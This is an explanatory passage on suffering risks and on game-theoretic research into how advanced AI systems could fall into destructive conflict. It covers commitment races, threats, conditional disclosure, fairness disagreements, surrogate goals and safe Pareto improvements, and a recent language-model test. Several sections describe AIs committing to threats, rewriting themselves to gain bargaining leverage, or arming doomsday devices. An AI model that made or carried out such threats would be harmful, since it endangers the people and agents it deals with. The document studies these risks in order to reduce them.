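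He also argues that no objective fact determines which computation a physical object is carrying out. Under some interpretations, but not others, the movements of kernels in a shaken bag of popcorn match the steps of a program that simulates a person being tortured. Tomasik had himself written that computations are relative to an observer, though he told Johnson that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others. The popcorn interpretation does seem unnatural, because someone would have to invent it after watching the kernels and could not use it to predict what they would do next. A computer running a simulation, by contrast, responds to new inputs in a regular way.

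Johnson takes a harder case from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a simulated brain runs entirely on encrypted data and the only key is hidden in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer appears to be shuffling meaningless symbols. It is not obvious whether the simulated brain is conscious, and appealing to natural interpretations does not help much.

Johnson hopes that each experience corresponds exactly to some mathematical object, and that the object's symmetry determines how pleasant the experience is. He acknowledges he does not yet know whether this is right. If it were, scientists could in principle measure suffering in a machine.

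His critique leaves the case for taking s-risks seriously mostly intact. Someone who is unsure whether digital minds can suffer should give the danger less weight, but should ignore it only if nearly certain that they cannot. Some routes to s-risks, such as the spread of wild animals, do not involve digital minds. The critique is a bigger problem for particular projects, because nobody can design a workforce of programs that do not suffer, or check that a company has done so, without a test for suffering that people with different intuitions would accept. Sotala and Gloor had called for research on the biological and computational basis of suffering that same year, which suggests that they also saw this gap.

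### Cluelessness and strategic readiness

Someone who accepts all of this may still have no idea what to do. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and it affects every attempt to shape the distant future. For example, persuading people to care about more kinds of beings may reduce s-risks, but it could also increase them. DiGiovanni notes that people who value digital minds or wild animals may want to create many more of them, and some would have miserable lives. A near miss would also be worse if the AI's creators had taught it to care about more kinds of minds.

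DiGiovanni offers two ways around the problem. The first relies on persistent states: if AI may soon lock in one of several possible futures, researchers only need to predict which actions make the better ones more likely in the near term, rather than trace every consequence for a million years. They still have to know which futures are better. The second is to leave the decisions to people who will know more, and meanwhile prepare by writing down what is known about risk factors, learning relevant fields and building a reputation for cooperation. This is safer, but it helps only if those people have enough time to act.

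The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since made the problem a research area of its own, called "strategic readiness". In its review of 2025, CLR reports that its staff developed frameworks for deciding when and how to intervene on s-risks, and summarised in a memo what makes an intervention "robust". CLR explains that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and that these tools should help staff judge whether an intervention would reduce s-risks or make them worse. Staff apply the tools to CLR's two main projects, on the characters that language models take on and on safer ways for AIs to bargain.

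For 2026, CLR planned to study how these projects might backfire, work out the conditions under which people could safely apply the results, and watch for signs that it was time to do so. It hoped to hire one researcher for this work. CLR takes the objection seriously in this plan, since it could conclude that it should wait. But much of the research is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly CLR tests its projects or whether any has ever failed.

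## How capable AI systems could end up in destructive conflict

AIs in conflict might threaten to create suffering, and the worse the threatened suffering, the stronger the threat. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with suffering, turned to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The Center believes that several agential (deliberate) s-risks are among the largest in expectation. It sees making powerful AI systems more cooperative as one of the most promising ways to reduce these risks, and thinks that people with other priorities for the long-run future should want this too.

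Wars and executed threats are usually bad for both sides. The victim suffers the harm, while the threatener uses resources to inflict it and may face retaliation. Yet game theorists know of several situations in which even highly intelligent agents would fail to make a deal, despite each reasoning flawlessly about its own interests.

### Clifton's research agenda

Jesse Clifton, CLR's executive director until January 2025, set out the research programme in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) in January 2020, two months before FRI took its new name. He looks for ways to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation, such as wars, coercion and situations in which everyone keeps making everyone else worse off, once AI has changed the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These failures don't require a superintelligence,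 since people who rely on narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in the same ways.

Clifton expects AI to change how powerful actors deal with each other. AI systems may be able to make commitments that others can rely on, rewrite themselves or build successors, and model each other's reasoning. All of these abilities can help or harm; for example, an AI could use binding commitments to uphold a treaty or to back up a threat.

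He starts with two standard games. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two rational players both defect and lose 2 each, although they would have lost only 1 each if both had cooperated. Political scientists have used this game to explain arms races.

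In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if they crash, each loses 10. Each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. If the drivers choose independently and neither can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each drives straight one time in ten. They then crash in one encounter in a hundred, even though neither has made a mistake.

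### Why rational agents fight

Real opponents can negotiate, which makes their wars harder to explain. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon proposed three reasons why rational states might still fight: they have private information, they cannot commit to a settlement, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton applied these explanations to AI and later added another cause, clashing commitments.

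The commitment problem arises when one side has no reason to keep a promise later. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of a country that expects its neighbour to become much stronger. The neighbour could promise not to grow stronger, or to pay compensation if it did. If nobody can enforce the promise, the first country may do better to attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

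The problem of indivisible stakes has a partial solution. Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want an object worth 100 units that they cannot share. They agree that A would have a 70% chance of winning a fight, and that each would lose 10 units by fighting. A fight is then worth 60 units to A and 20 to B on average. They could instead have a simulator they both trust play out the war, and give the object to the simulated winner. This would be worth 70 units to A and 30 to B on average, because they avoid the losses of a real war. Clifton takes this argument from the political scientist Robert Powell and concludes that indivisible stakes are the least plausible of Fearon's explanations. But the loser of the simulated war gets nothing and would still rather fight. The solution therefore works only if both sides can commit to accepting the result, which makes indivisible stakes a commitment problem.

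Being better able to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Each driver so has a reason to do it first, and if both do it at once, they crash. Writers on AI call this a commitment race. AIs, or the people who oversee them, may want to commit to a threat as early as possible to improve their bargaining position. Clifton notes that the law usually prevents people from binding themselves in this way. For instance, it doesn't let someone arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. AIs that can rewrite themselves may not face this limit.

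The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version of the problem in its more recent agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off regardless of their original strategies. In the example, two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before either notices the other's. An AI could add an escape clause that drops its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But it might decide not to, because an opponent that saw the clause could exploit it by demanding more.

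Transparency does not clearly help. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts to build a doomsday machine, and can react before the machine is finished. But a commitment can only influence a rival who can see it, so transparency also makes dangerous commitments more useful. Clifton left open when transparency does more good than harm.

### A fight over hidden strength

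Suppose now that A has private information about its strength. A and B dispute 100 units that they can divide as they like. If they fight, each still loses 10 units, and the winner takes all 100. A wins with a probability of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The two cases are equally likely, and only A knows which is true. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

If A is strong, it expects 70 − 10 = 60 units from fighting and rejects anything less. If A is weak, it expects 30 − 10 = 20 and accepts any offer of at least 20. B could offer 60, which A would accept in either case, and keep a certain 40. B could instead offer 20, which A would accept only if it is weak. B would then keep 80 if A is weak and expect 30 − 10 = 20 from fighting if A is strong, an average of 50. B therefore does better with the low offer, and they fight when A is strong, which is half the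 time.

| B's offer | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | 40 |
| 20 | A gets 20, B gets 80 | They fight: A expects 60, B expects 20 | 50 |
| 20 or 60, after A has proved its strength or declined to | A gets 20, B gets 80 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | 60 |

Each fight wastes 20 units, and B would have been better off offering 60 to a strong A. But the low offer is reasonable given what B knows. If *q* is the probability that A is strong, the low offer brings B an average of 80 − 60*q*, which is more than 40 as long as *q* is below two thirds. More intelligence would help B only if it gave B a better idea of A's strength.

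B is more careful when a fight would do more damage, but only beyond a certain point. If a fight does *c* units of damage to each side, the generous offer leaves B with 30 + *c*, while the low offer still brings an average of 50. B takes the gamble whenever *c* is below 20. When *c* is 19 they fight half the time, and when it is 25 they never fight. But if B thought A had only a 40% chance of being strong, it would gamble even when *c* is 25. So two AIs with highly destructive weapons may avoid war more often than two with less destructive ones, but they would lose far more if one of them misjudged the other.

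B learns nothing if A says it is strong. A weak A would say the same, because B would raise its offer from 20 to 60 if it believed the claim.

Verifiable disclosure prevents the fight. If A can let B inspect it, a strong A proves its strength and B offers 60. A weak A can no longer pass as strong, because B can infer weakness from its refusal to be inspected. Economists call this "unraveling". With no fights, B's average rises to 60, as the last row of the table shows.

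In this example, however, all the savings go to B. If A is strong, it gets 60 with or without the inspection, and it would rather fight if the inspection reduced that by even one unit. B could promise 65 in return for proof, but after seeing the proof it would do better to offer only 60. A therefore needs a binding commitment from B before providing proof.

### Conditional disclosure

Inspections can also reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army has a weak point in one of two places. Its opponent would not risk a surprise attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. But inspectors who came to measure the army's strength would also find the weak point. If A lost 15 units to such an attack in the worked example, a strong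 A would be left with 45 after proving its strength, and would prefer to fight and expect 60. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that war can occur in such a case even though both sides are able to disclose everything.

In their solution, A discloses its strength only if B has already committed to an agreed division and to not exploiting the weak point. Suppose the division gives A 70 if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. A strong A then gets 10 more than it would from fighting, a weak A does no worse than under the low offer, and B gets 55 on average instead of 50.

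DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability can, in equilibrium, reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could get if all the others punished it. This includes efficient outcomes. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered agents that can make commitments but cannot prove what they know. Their agreements must also give nobody a reason to lie about their private information, and sometimes no efficient agreement meets this condition. The condition does not apply to agents that can verify each other's information.

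The agents bargain through devices, which are rules that can take the other agents' rules into account. If every agent submits the agreed device, each device discloses its owner's information and carries out the deal. If one agent submits a different device, the other agents' devices withhold their owners' information from that agent and punish it. In this simple form, they would punish even a device that behaved identically to the agreed one but was written differently.

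DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that responds to what other programs do. It builds on Caspar Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates its counterpart playing against it and copies the counterpart's move. Without the chance of unconditional cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever. The new program also decides when to disclose private information. It is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with a cheat. If the probability of unconditional cooperation is 1%, the theorem limits what a cheat can gain to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

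DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither AI systems nor human institutions meet these assumptions today. An agent has to show that the code it has disclosed controls its behaviour, and its opponent must not be able to read its secrets from that code before agreeing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and send out only their decisions. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another agent had refused to disclose.

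Neural networks make this harder, because a commitment may be hidden in millions of parameters. Two networks trained by different companies may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the companies have coordinated beforehand. The theorem also assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each piece of private information is. And it proves only that peaceful equilibria exist. There are usually many, and the agents still have to settle on one.

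### Agents with different standards of fairness

Disagreement over which peaceful outcome to choose can itself lead to conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when two developers separately train cooperative agents that follow different ideas of fairness. In its simplest case, a variant of a well-known game, two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about the composer. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing.

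| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A utilitarian chooses Bach because the total is highest. An egalitarian chooses Stravinsky because the worse-off player gets more. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two gains, which favours the coin. All three standards are impartial, meaning that they ignore which player is which, so impartiality does not settle the choice in the table. It does rule out some unreasonable demands. For example, no impartial standard would favour payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

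The researchers trained agents on a repeated version of this game and on a more complicated one in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. The agents can pick up a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Each agent can also take disagreement coins of its own colour without the other's help. Their combined gain is highest if both always go for the cooperation coins, but a standard that penalises inequality allows the disadvantaged agent to take a disagreement coin occasionally.

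One of the training methods was a form of tit-for-tat. Each agent learned a cooperative strategy that maximised a chosen standard of fairness, and a punishment strategy that minimised its opponent's reward. It switched to punishment when it detected that its opponent was not cooperating. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs and scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result according to at least one of the standards. The table gives the scores for the coin game. "Total" agents maximise the sum of the rewards, "equality" agents also penalise inequality, and "flexible" agents accept both standards.

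| First agent | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent maximised the total and the second cared about equality, cooperation almost collapsed, with a score of 0.12. The researchers observed that agents in this game mistook some of their opponents' actions for defection and punished them, although the opponents were following an impartial standard. With the standards reversed, the score was 0.92. The rules of the game suggest that this difference arises because a disadvantaged agent that thinks it is entitled to extra coins takes them, and is punished if the other agent disagrees. If only the advantaged agent thinks the other deserves extra coins, the other never takes them, so there is nothing to punish. Different standards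 may therefore be harmless unless one agent claims more than the other's standard allows.

Stastny and colleagues compared these results with games that have only one cooperative outcome, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in those games. The failures in the earlier games came from disagreement about how to cooperate, which agents trained only to recognise defection cannot handle.

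The flexible agents first check whether the opponent is following another acceptable standard. If so, they choose again at random from the standards they accept, and they punish only real defection. Making the second agent flexible raised the score of the failing pair from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up playing by the stubborn agent's standard. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the other side builds a flexible one, as in the game of Chicken. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off between being cooperative and hard to exploit persists even when the agents can communicate.

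The experiments show that a disagreement about fairness is enough to ruin cooperation between agents that would each cooperate with a copy of themselves. They give little evidence of how often this will happen in practice, because the researchers chose the agents' standards of fairness. The tit-for-tat agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators rarely do, and they could not discuss what would be fair. Stastny and colleagues suggested training future agents to deliberate together about which standard to use.

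### Whether advanced AIs would bargain well

Clifton takes seriously the objection that a superintelligence would avoid a war it does not want. An advanced AI could let its opponents inspect copies of it until they understood its commitments. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which would solve the commitment problem. If AIs can do all this, research on AI conflict may be unnecessary.

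Clifton replies that AIs may not be able to do this in time. They could become able to start a destructive war well before they can design a trustworthy successor, and the first powerful AIs might be little better than humans at solving these problems. Even if an AI could make itself more transparent, the work might take so long that the AI would fall behind a rival. Some limits may also be permanent, because a large AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power.

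The first two replies concern a transitional period, and the third is speculative. Clashing commitments are harder to solve, because even an AI that can make perfectly credible commitments and disclose everything may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to. Clifton suggests that AIs could reduce this danger with a series of fallback agreements. If their first commitments clash, they try a second way of bargaining, and if that fails too, a third. This might work well, but the AIs would have to agree on the fallbacks before their commitments clash.

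In its agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) concedes that advanced AIs will probably use such methods by default. It still thinks the work is worthwhile, because AIs or the people overseeing them might accidentally rule out these methods early on, and the stakes are very high. The case for the research therefore depends on a fairly small chance of an enormous loss, as do many arguments about s-risks.

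Another objection is that ordinary alignment research would solve the problem, since most people do not want a catastrophic war and an AI that does what they want would avoid one. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) treats this as one of the conditions to examine before investing in separate work on conflict. An aligned AI might still go along with its overseers in making a bad commitment, or learn their biases about how to bargain. Clifton therefore proposes a manual telling overseers which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. The aim is for the first aligned AIs to start out well enough to work out the rest without making irreversible mistakes.

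Some AIs might not want to avoid conflict. An agent that values harm to its opponent, for example, loses less from a war by its own standards. Clifton considers it unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful that no settlement could satisfy it, but milder spite would still leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Training that rewards AIs for beating their opponents might produce such preferences.

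Attempts to help could also backfire. Perfect commitment and disclosure would remove some causes of war, but a small improvement in either might make things worse. For example, if threats became somewhat more credible, agents might make more of them and have to carry out more of them.

There is some evidence that AI systems do not automatically become better negotiators as training improves their results. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which a negotiating agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with human partners more often than one trained to imitate people. These agents were far simpler than today's language models, which can discuss fairness and explain their offers. Interest in the subject has also spread well beyond CLR. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical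 report, has more than 40 authors, including Clifton and Oesterheld.

CLR's evidence on current language models is mostly anecdotal. Its staff have found the models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, an unusual bargaining method, even when given a lot of context, though the models help with some other conceptual tasks. A model could reason poorly about the theory of this method and still bargain well, so CLR plans to test for a more specific failure, in which models endorse commitments that would prevent them from using such methods later. CLR thinks clear failures will plausibly appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it does not know how well results from current models will apply to future ones.

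## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Inspections, treaties and shared standards of fairness can make conflict between AIs less likely. In 2016 Caspar Oesterheld, then at FRI, thought of a way to make such conflict less harmful by giving an AI something worthless to care about, so that opponents threaten that instead. He did not publish the idea at the time. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

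In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can therefore threaten to kill her unless she pays. To protect herself, Alice changes her goals so that she cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. If Alice refuses to pay and he makes it, she is still alive. Baumann doubts that people can deliberately change their goals like this, though he suggests that outrage over burnt flags or holy books might work in a similar way. Engineers could give an AI such a goal from the start.

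### A threat in numbers

Suppose an AI acts for a company, and a threatener demands 2 units. If the AI refuses, the threatener will do 10 units of damage to the company and lose 1 unit itself. The AI sometimes refuses, because it may doubt the threat or want to discourage others from making similar ones. Say it gives in 80% of the time, and the threatener carries out the threat whenever the AI refuses. The company then loses 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 units on average, and the threatener gains 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4.

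Now the company builds the AI to treat the destruction of a worthless token as a loss of 10. The threatener also loses 1 by destroying the token. The AI still pays 80% of the time, so the threatener still gains 1.4, but the company loses nothing when the threatener carries out the threat.

| Target of the threat | How often the AI pays | Company's average loss | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
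| The company | 80% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| The token | 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| The token | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| The token | 100% | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows show why the AI must give in exactly as often as before. If it paid only half the time to save the token, the threatener would do better to go back to threatening the company. If it always paid, threats would become more profitable and probably more common. If they became twice as common, the company would lose 4 for every 3.6 it used to lose. Even when everything works, the company still loses 1.6 because a surrogate goal does not prevent extortion.

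In the first two rows the threatener gains the same amount, so it has no reason to prefer the token. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests making the token threat slightly more profitable than a real one by having the AI respond to a token threat that costs the threatener 1 as it would to a real threat that costs 1.1. A real threat would then need to cost 1.1 to have the same effect, and the threatener would gain only 1.38 from it. A larger premium could also compensate the threatener for the risk that the AI does not really care about the token.

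### Baumann's conditions

Bob has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If he suspects a trick, he will threaten her life as before, which leaves her no worse off than without the surrogate goal. But once Alice has changed her goals, she has a reason to keep the change secret, because anyone who knows about it can use it against her. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. With AIs the problem might disappear, since a threatener may be able to check its target's goals by running an accurate simulation of it.

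The new goal should also not distract Alice from her other goals. Platinum spheres of that size are so rare that she would hardly ever need to think about them. She could also care about them only when someone makes one as a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. Bob might also threaten both to kill her and to make a sphere if he wants the biggest threat possible. Alice can make this less likely by caring more about larger spheres, so that Bob can raise the stakes without threatening her life.

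The two threats must also stay equally attractive to Bob as circumstances change. Making the sphere might become easier if mining improves, or harder if other industries use up the platinum. It is also legal, unlike murder. Baumann particularly warns against surrogate goals that make threats less profitable, because Bob might punish Alice for adopting such a goal, and he would aim the punishment at something she really values. In a 2018 follow-up post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann added that the two sides usually do not know exactly how attractive different threats are. In the company example, a threatener that has to spend 2 to destroy the token gains only 1.2 by threatening it, so it will threaten the company instead.

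The problem becomes harder still when many people use surrogate goals. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. Threatening Alice's life would then be the only way for Bob to pressure the whole family at once. They could all choose the same sphere, but each might prefer a less common goal that attracts fewer threats. Baumann did not know how to solve this.

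Yudkowsky thought the idea failed for another reason. Once Alice truly cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann answered that Alice could commit to keeping her new goals, for example by valuing them for their own sake. He also pointed out that under some decision theories, an agent should choose the best overall policy and stick to it. Such an agent could treat threats against the sphere as serious without changing its goals.

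### Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory

The company in the example decides what its AI cares about and leaves the AI to decide when to pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed a general theory of this kind of delegation. In their main example, geologists have found oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. In the table, Aliceland chooses the row and Bobbesia the column, and Aliceland's payoff comes first.

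| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war, and even very good strategists may fail to settle who should back down. The parliaments could agree on a division in advance, but each might refuse to share the desert because it expects its own commission to win it without a fight.

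The parliaments can avoid this dispute by changing their commissions' instructions. Each parliament tells its commission to raise no army, on condition that the other parliament does the same. It also has the commission treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war, for example by tying the commissioners' pay to the new payoffs.

| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, no army | −3, −3 for the commissions; 1, 1 for the countries | 2, 0 |
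| Refrain, no army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

For the commissions, this is the same game as the one with armies. They should therefore both demand the desert exactly when they would have before, but when they do, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. If each commission demands the desert one time in four, which is an equilibrium of the game, war breaks out one time in sixteen by default, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments do not need to know these probabilities, because each country gains 4 if there would have been a war and loses nothing otherwise.

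Oesterheld and Conitzer write Π(Γ) for the outcome when the representatives play a game Γ. A second game Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if every original player's payoff from Π(Γ′) is at least as high as from Π(Γ), with certainty. It is a strict SPI if, in addition, at least one player has some chance of doing better. To show that a game is an SPI, they make two assumptions about the representatives:

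1. They never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such an action does not change how they play.
2. Once such actions are gone, they play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent if one turns into the other when we rename the actions and change the scale on which we measure each player's payoffs.

The first assumption is standard in game theory, at least if the representatives cannot make further commitments. The second is more open to doubt. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people often use names and context to coordinate, and this assumption ignores both. For example, a commission might be more willing to send an unarmed leader than an army, even if the contract punishes both clashes equally. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, but they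 do not work out how to include it.

Bobbesia could still cheat by raising an army after Aliceland has agreed not to. To address this, Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that each parliament submits an instruction to follow the new rules if the other parliament's instruction is the same, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. They prove that such instructions can sustain any SPI in equilibrium, provided that the default gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

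Sometimes only one side needs to change its instructions, as with Alice's sphere. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 does better by stealing from it, so Robot 2 guards it, which slows both down. The robots must also choose between two projects, and their owners disagree about which is better. If Robot 1's owner rules out theft, Robot 2 no longer needs to guard the resource. But this changes how much Robot 1's owner gains from each project, and could change which project the robots end up with. She therefore tells Robot 1 to value the projects as if it were still stealing from a guarded resource. The robots should then choose as before, and each owner gains at least 1 unit whatever they choose.

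An owner with this much control could order her robot to work on her favourite project and leave the other side to adapt. In the journal version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that people often retaliate when someone forces an unfair deal on them. Their evidence is the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split.

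### Finding an SPI

Checking that a proposed game is an SPI is easy under these assumptions, but finding one can be very hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, even with two players, so no known method is fast in every case. A searcher first removes the actions that nobody would choose, then tries to match each remaining action with one from the original game so that every outcome is at least as good for everyone. In the desert example, each country has two remaining actions to match with four original ones, which gives 12 possible matchings for each country and 144 for both. With 20 actions on each side, of which 10 remain, there are about 4.5 × 10²³ combined matchings.

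The problem becomes much easier if the representatives can choose between tokens, meaningless labels that stand for the original actions, and then carry out whatever the principals have attached to the result. For instance, if the chosen labels stand for war, both countries might still refrain from fighting. With tokens, a strict SPI exists whenever the representatives might reach an outcome that leaves room for improvement, and a computer can check this quickly. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this does not suit every game. For example, drivers who play Chicken to impress their friends would no longer impress them if they agreed never to crash.

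In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld developed the method, relying on commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, November 2026) also allows the players to destroy some of their own gains, pay each other, or make deals with outsiders. Destroying gains can help because a new game may be equivalent to the old one only if some of its outcomes are worse than they could be.

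The deals with outsiders work like insurance in reverse. Suppose two drivers play a version of Chicken in which each gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. They agree to play with tokens instead and never to crash. If both choose "dare", they take a safe outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each of them at −9, as if they had crashed. They should therefore choose "dare" as often as before. If each does so one time in six, both do one time in 36, and the promise to pay is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, to the outsider. The drivers can sell the promise for up to that price and share the money.

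To find out how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments produced SPIs considerably more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments also let the players divide the gains in more ways, which gave them more to disagree about. Games with random payoffs may not resemble real conflicts, so these results are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often countries or AIs could use them.

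### Why an agent might still refuse

The parliaments know that the new instructions are better than their default, but some third instruction might be better than both. Oesterheld has acknowledged this gap in the argument for SPIs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, tried to close it for agents that act through programs and can read each other's programs. Unlike the parliaments, these agents have definite beliefs about what their opponents will do, and each chooses what it expects to be best for itself.

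The SPI in their paper is renegotiation. An agent takes the program it would have used anyway and adds a clause. If the two agents' programs conflict and both have the clause, each proposes less destructive outcomes, and they accept one that both have proposed. In DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fight for control, but the second AI does not set off the device.

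DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent prefers to use renegotiation and does at least as well as if it had given in completely. In the game of Chicken above, a driver who gives in completely gets 1, so each driver would get at least 1 instead of −9. The drivers only need to include this fallback among the outcomes they would accept, and do not have to agree in advance on the best alternative to a crash.

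The main danger is that an SPI may lead the players to choose worse strategies to begin with, even though it improves on any given pair of strategies. In the Chicken example, a driver who knows that a crash will turn into a payoff of 1 has no reason to swerve. If the other driver dares, he gets 1 whether he dares or swerves, and if the other swerves, he gets 5 by daring instead of 3. If both reason like this, they always dare and get 1 each, although in the original game they would have averaged about 2.7 by daring one time in six. Economists know the same problem from insurance, where people take less care of things they have insured.

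An agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) because it expects others to demand more once conflict is less harmful. It could protect itself by taking part only if the other side makes the same demands as it would have if the agent had refused. But it might also fear that agents who refuse will bargain harder against those who accept. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, a list of its publications, describes a 2026 post about a related temptation to refuse in order to look aggressive. Two agents might also insist on different SPIs, which would bring back the disagreement that SPIs were supposed to avoid.

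DiGiovanni and colleagues' result deals with all three problems, but only under strong assumptions. The agents choose their programs independently, so neither can announce a demand first and hope the other will adapt. Each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. And they do not expect opponents who refuse to renegotiate to punish those who are willing. The argument for this last assumption is that an agent can reserve the fallback for opponents who do not exploit it. DiGiovanni now writes that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. He also concedes that agents might react simply to whether an opponent uses SPIs at all.

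### A test with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., April 2026) describes an attempt to give language models surrogate goals. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn the $100 instead, which would cost the rival the same amount but not harm the business. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with such pairs of threats and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often.

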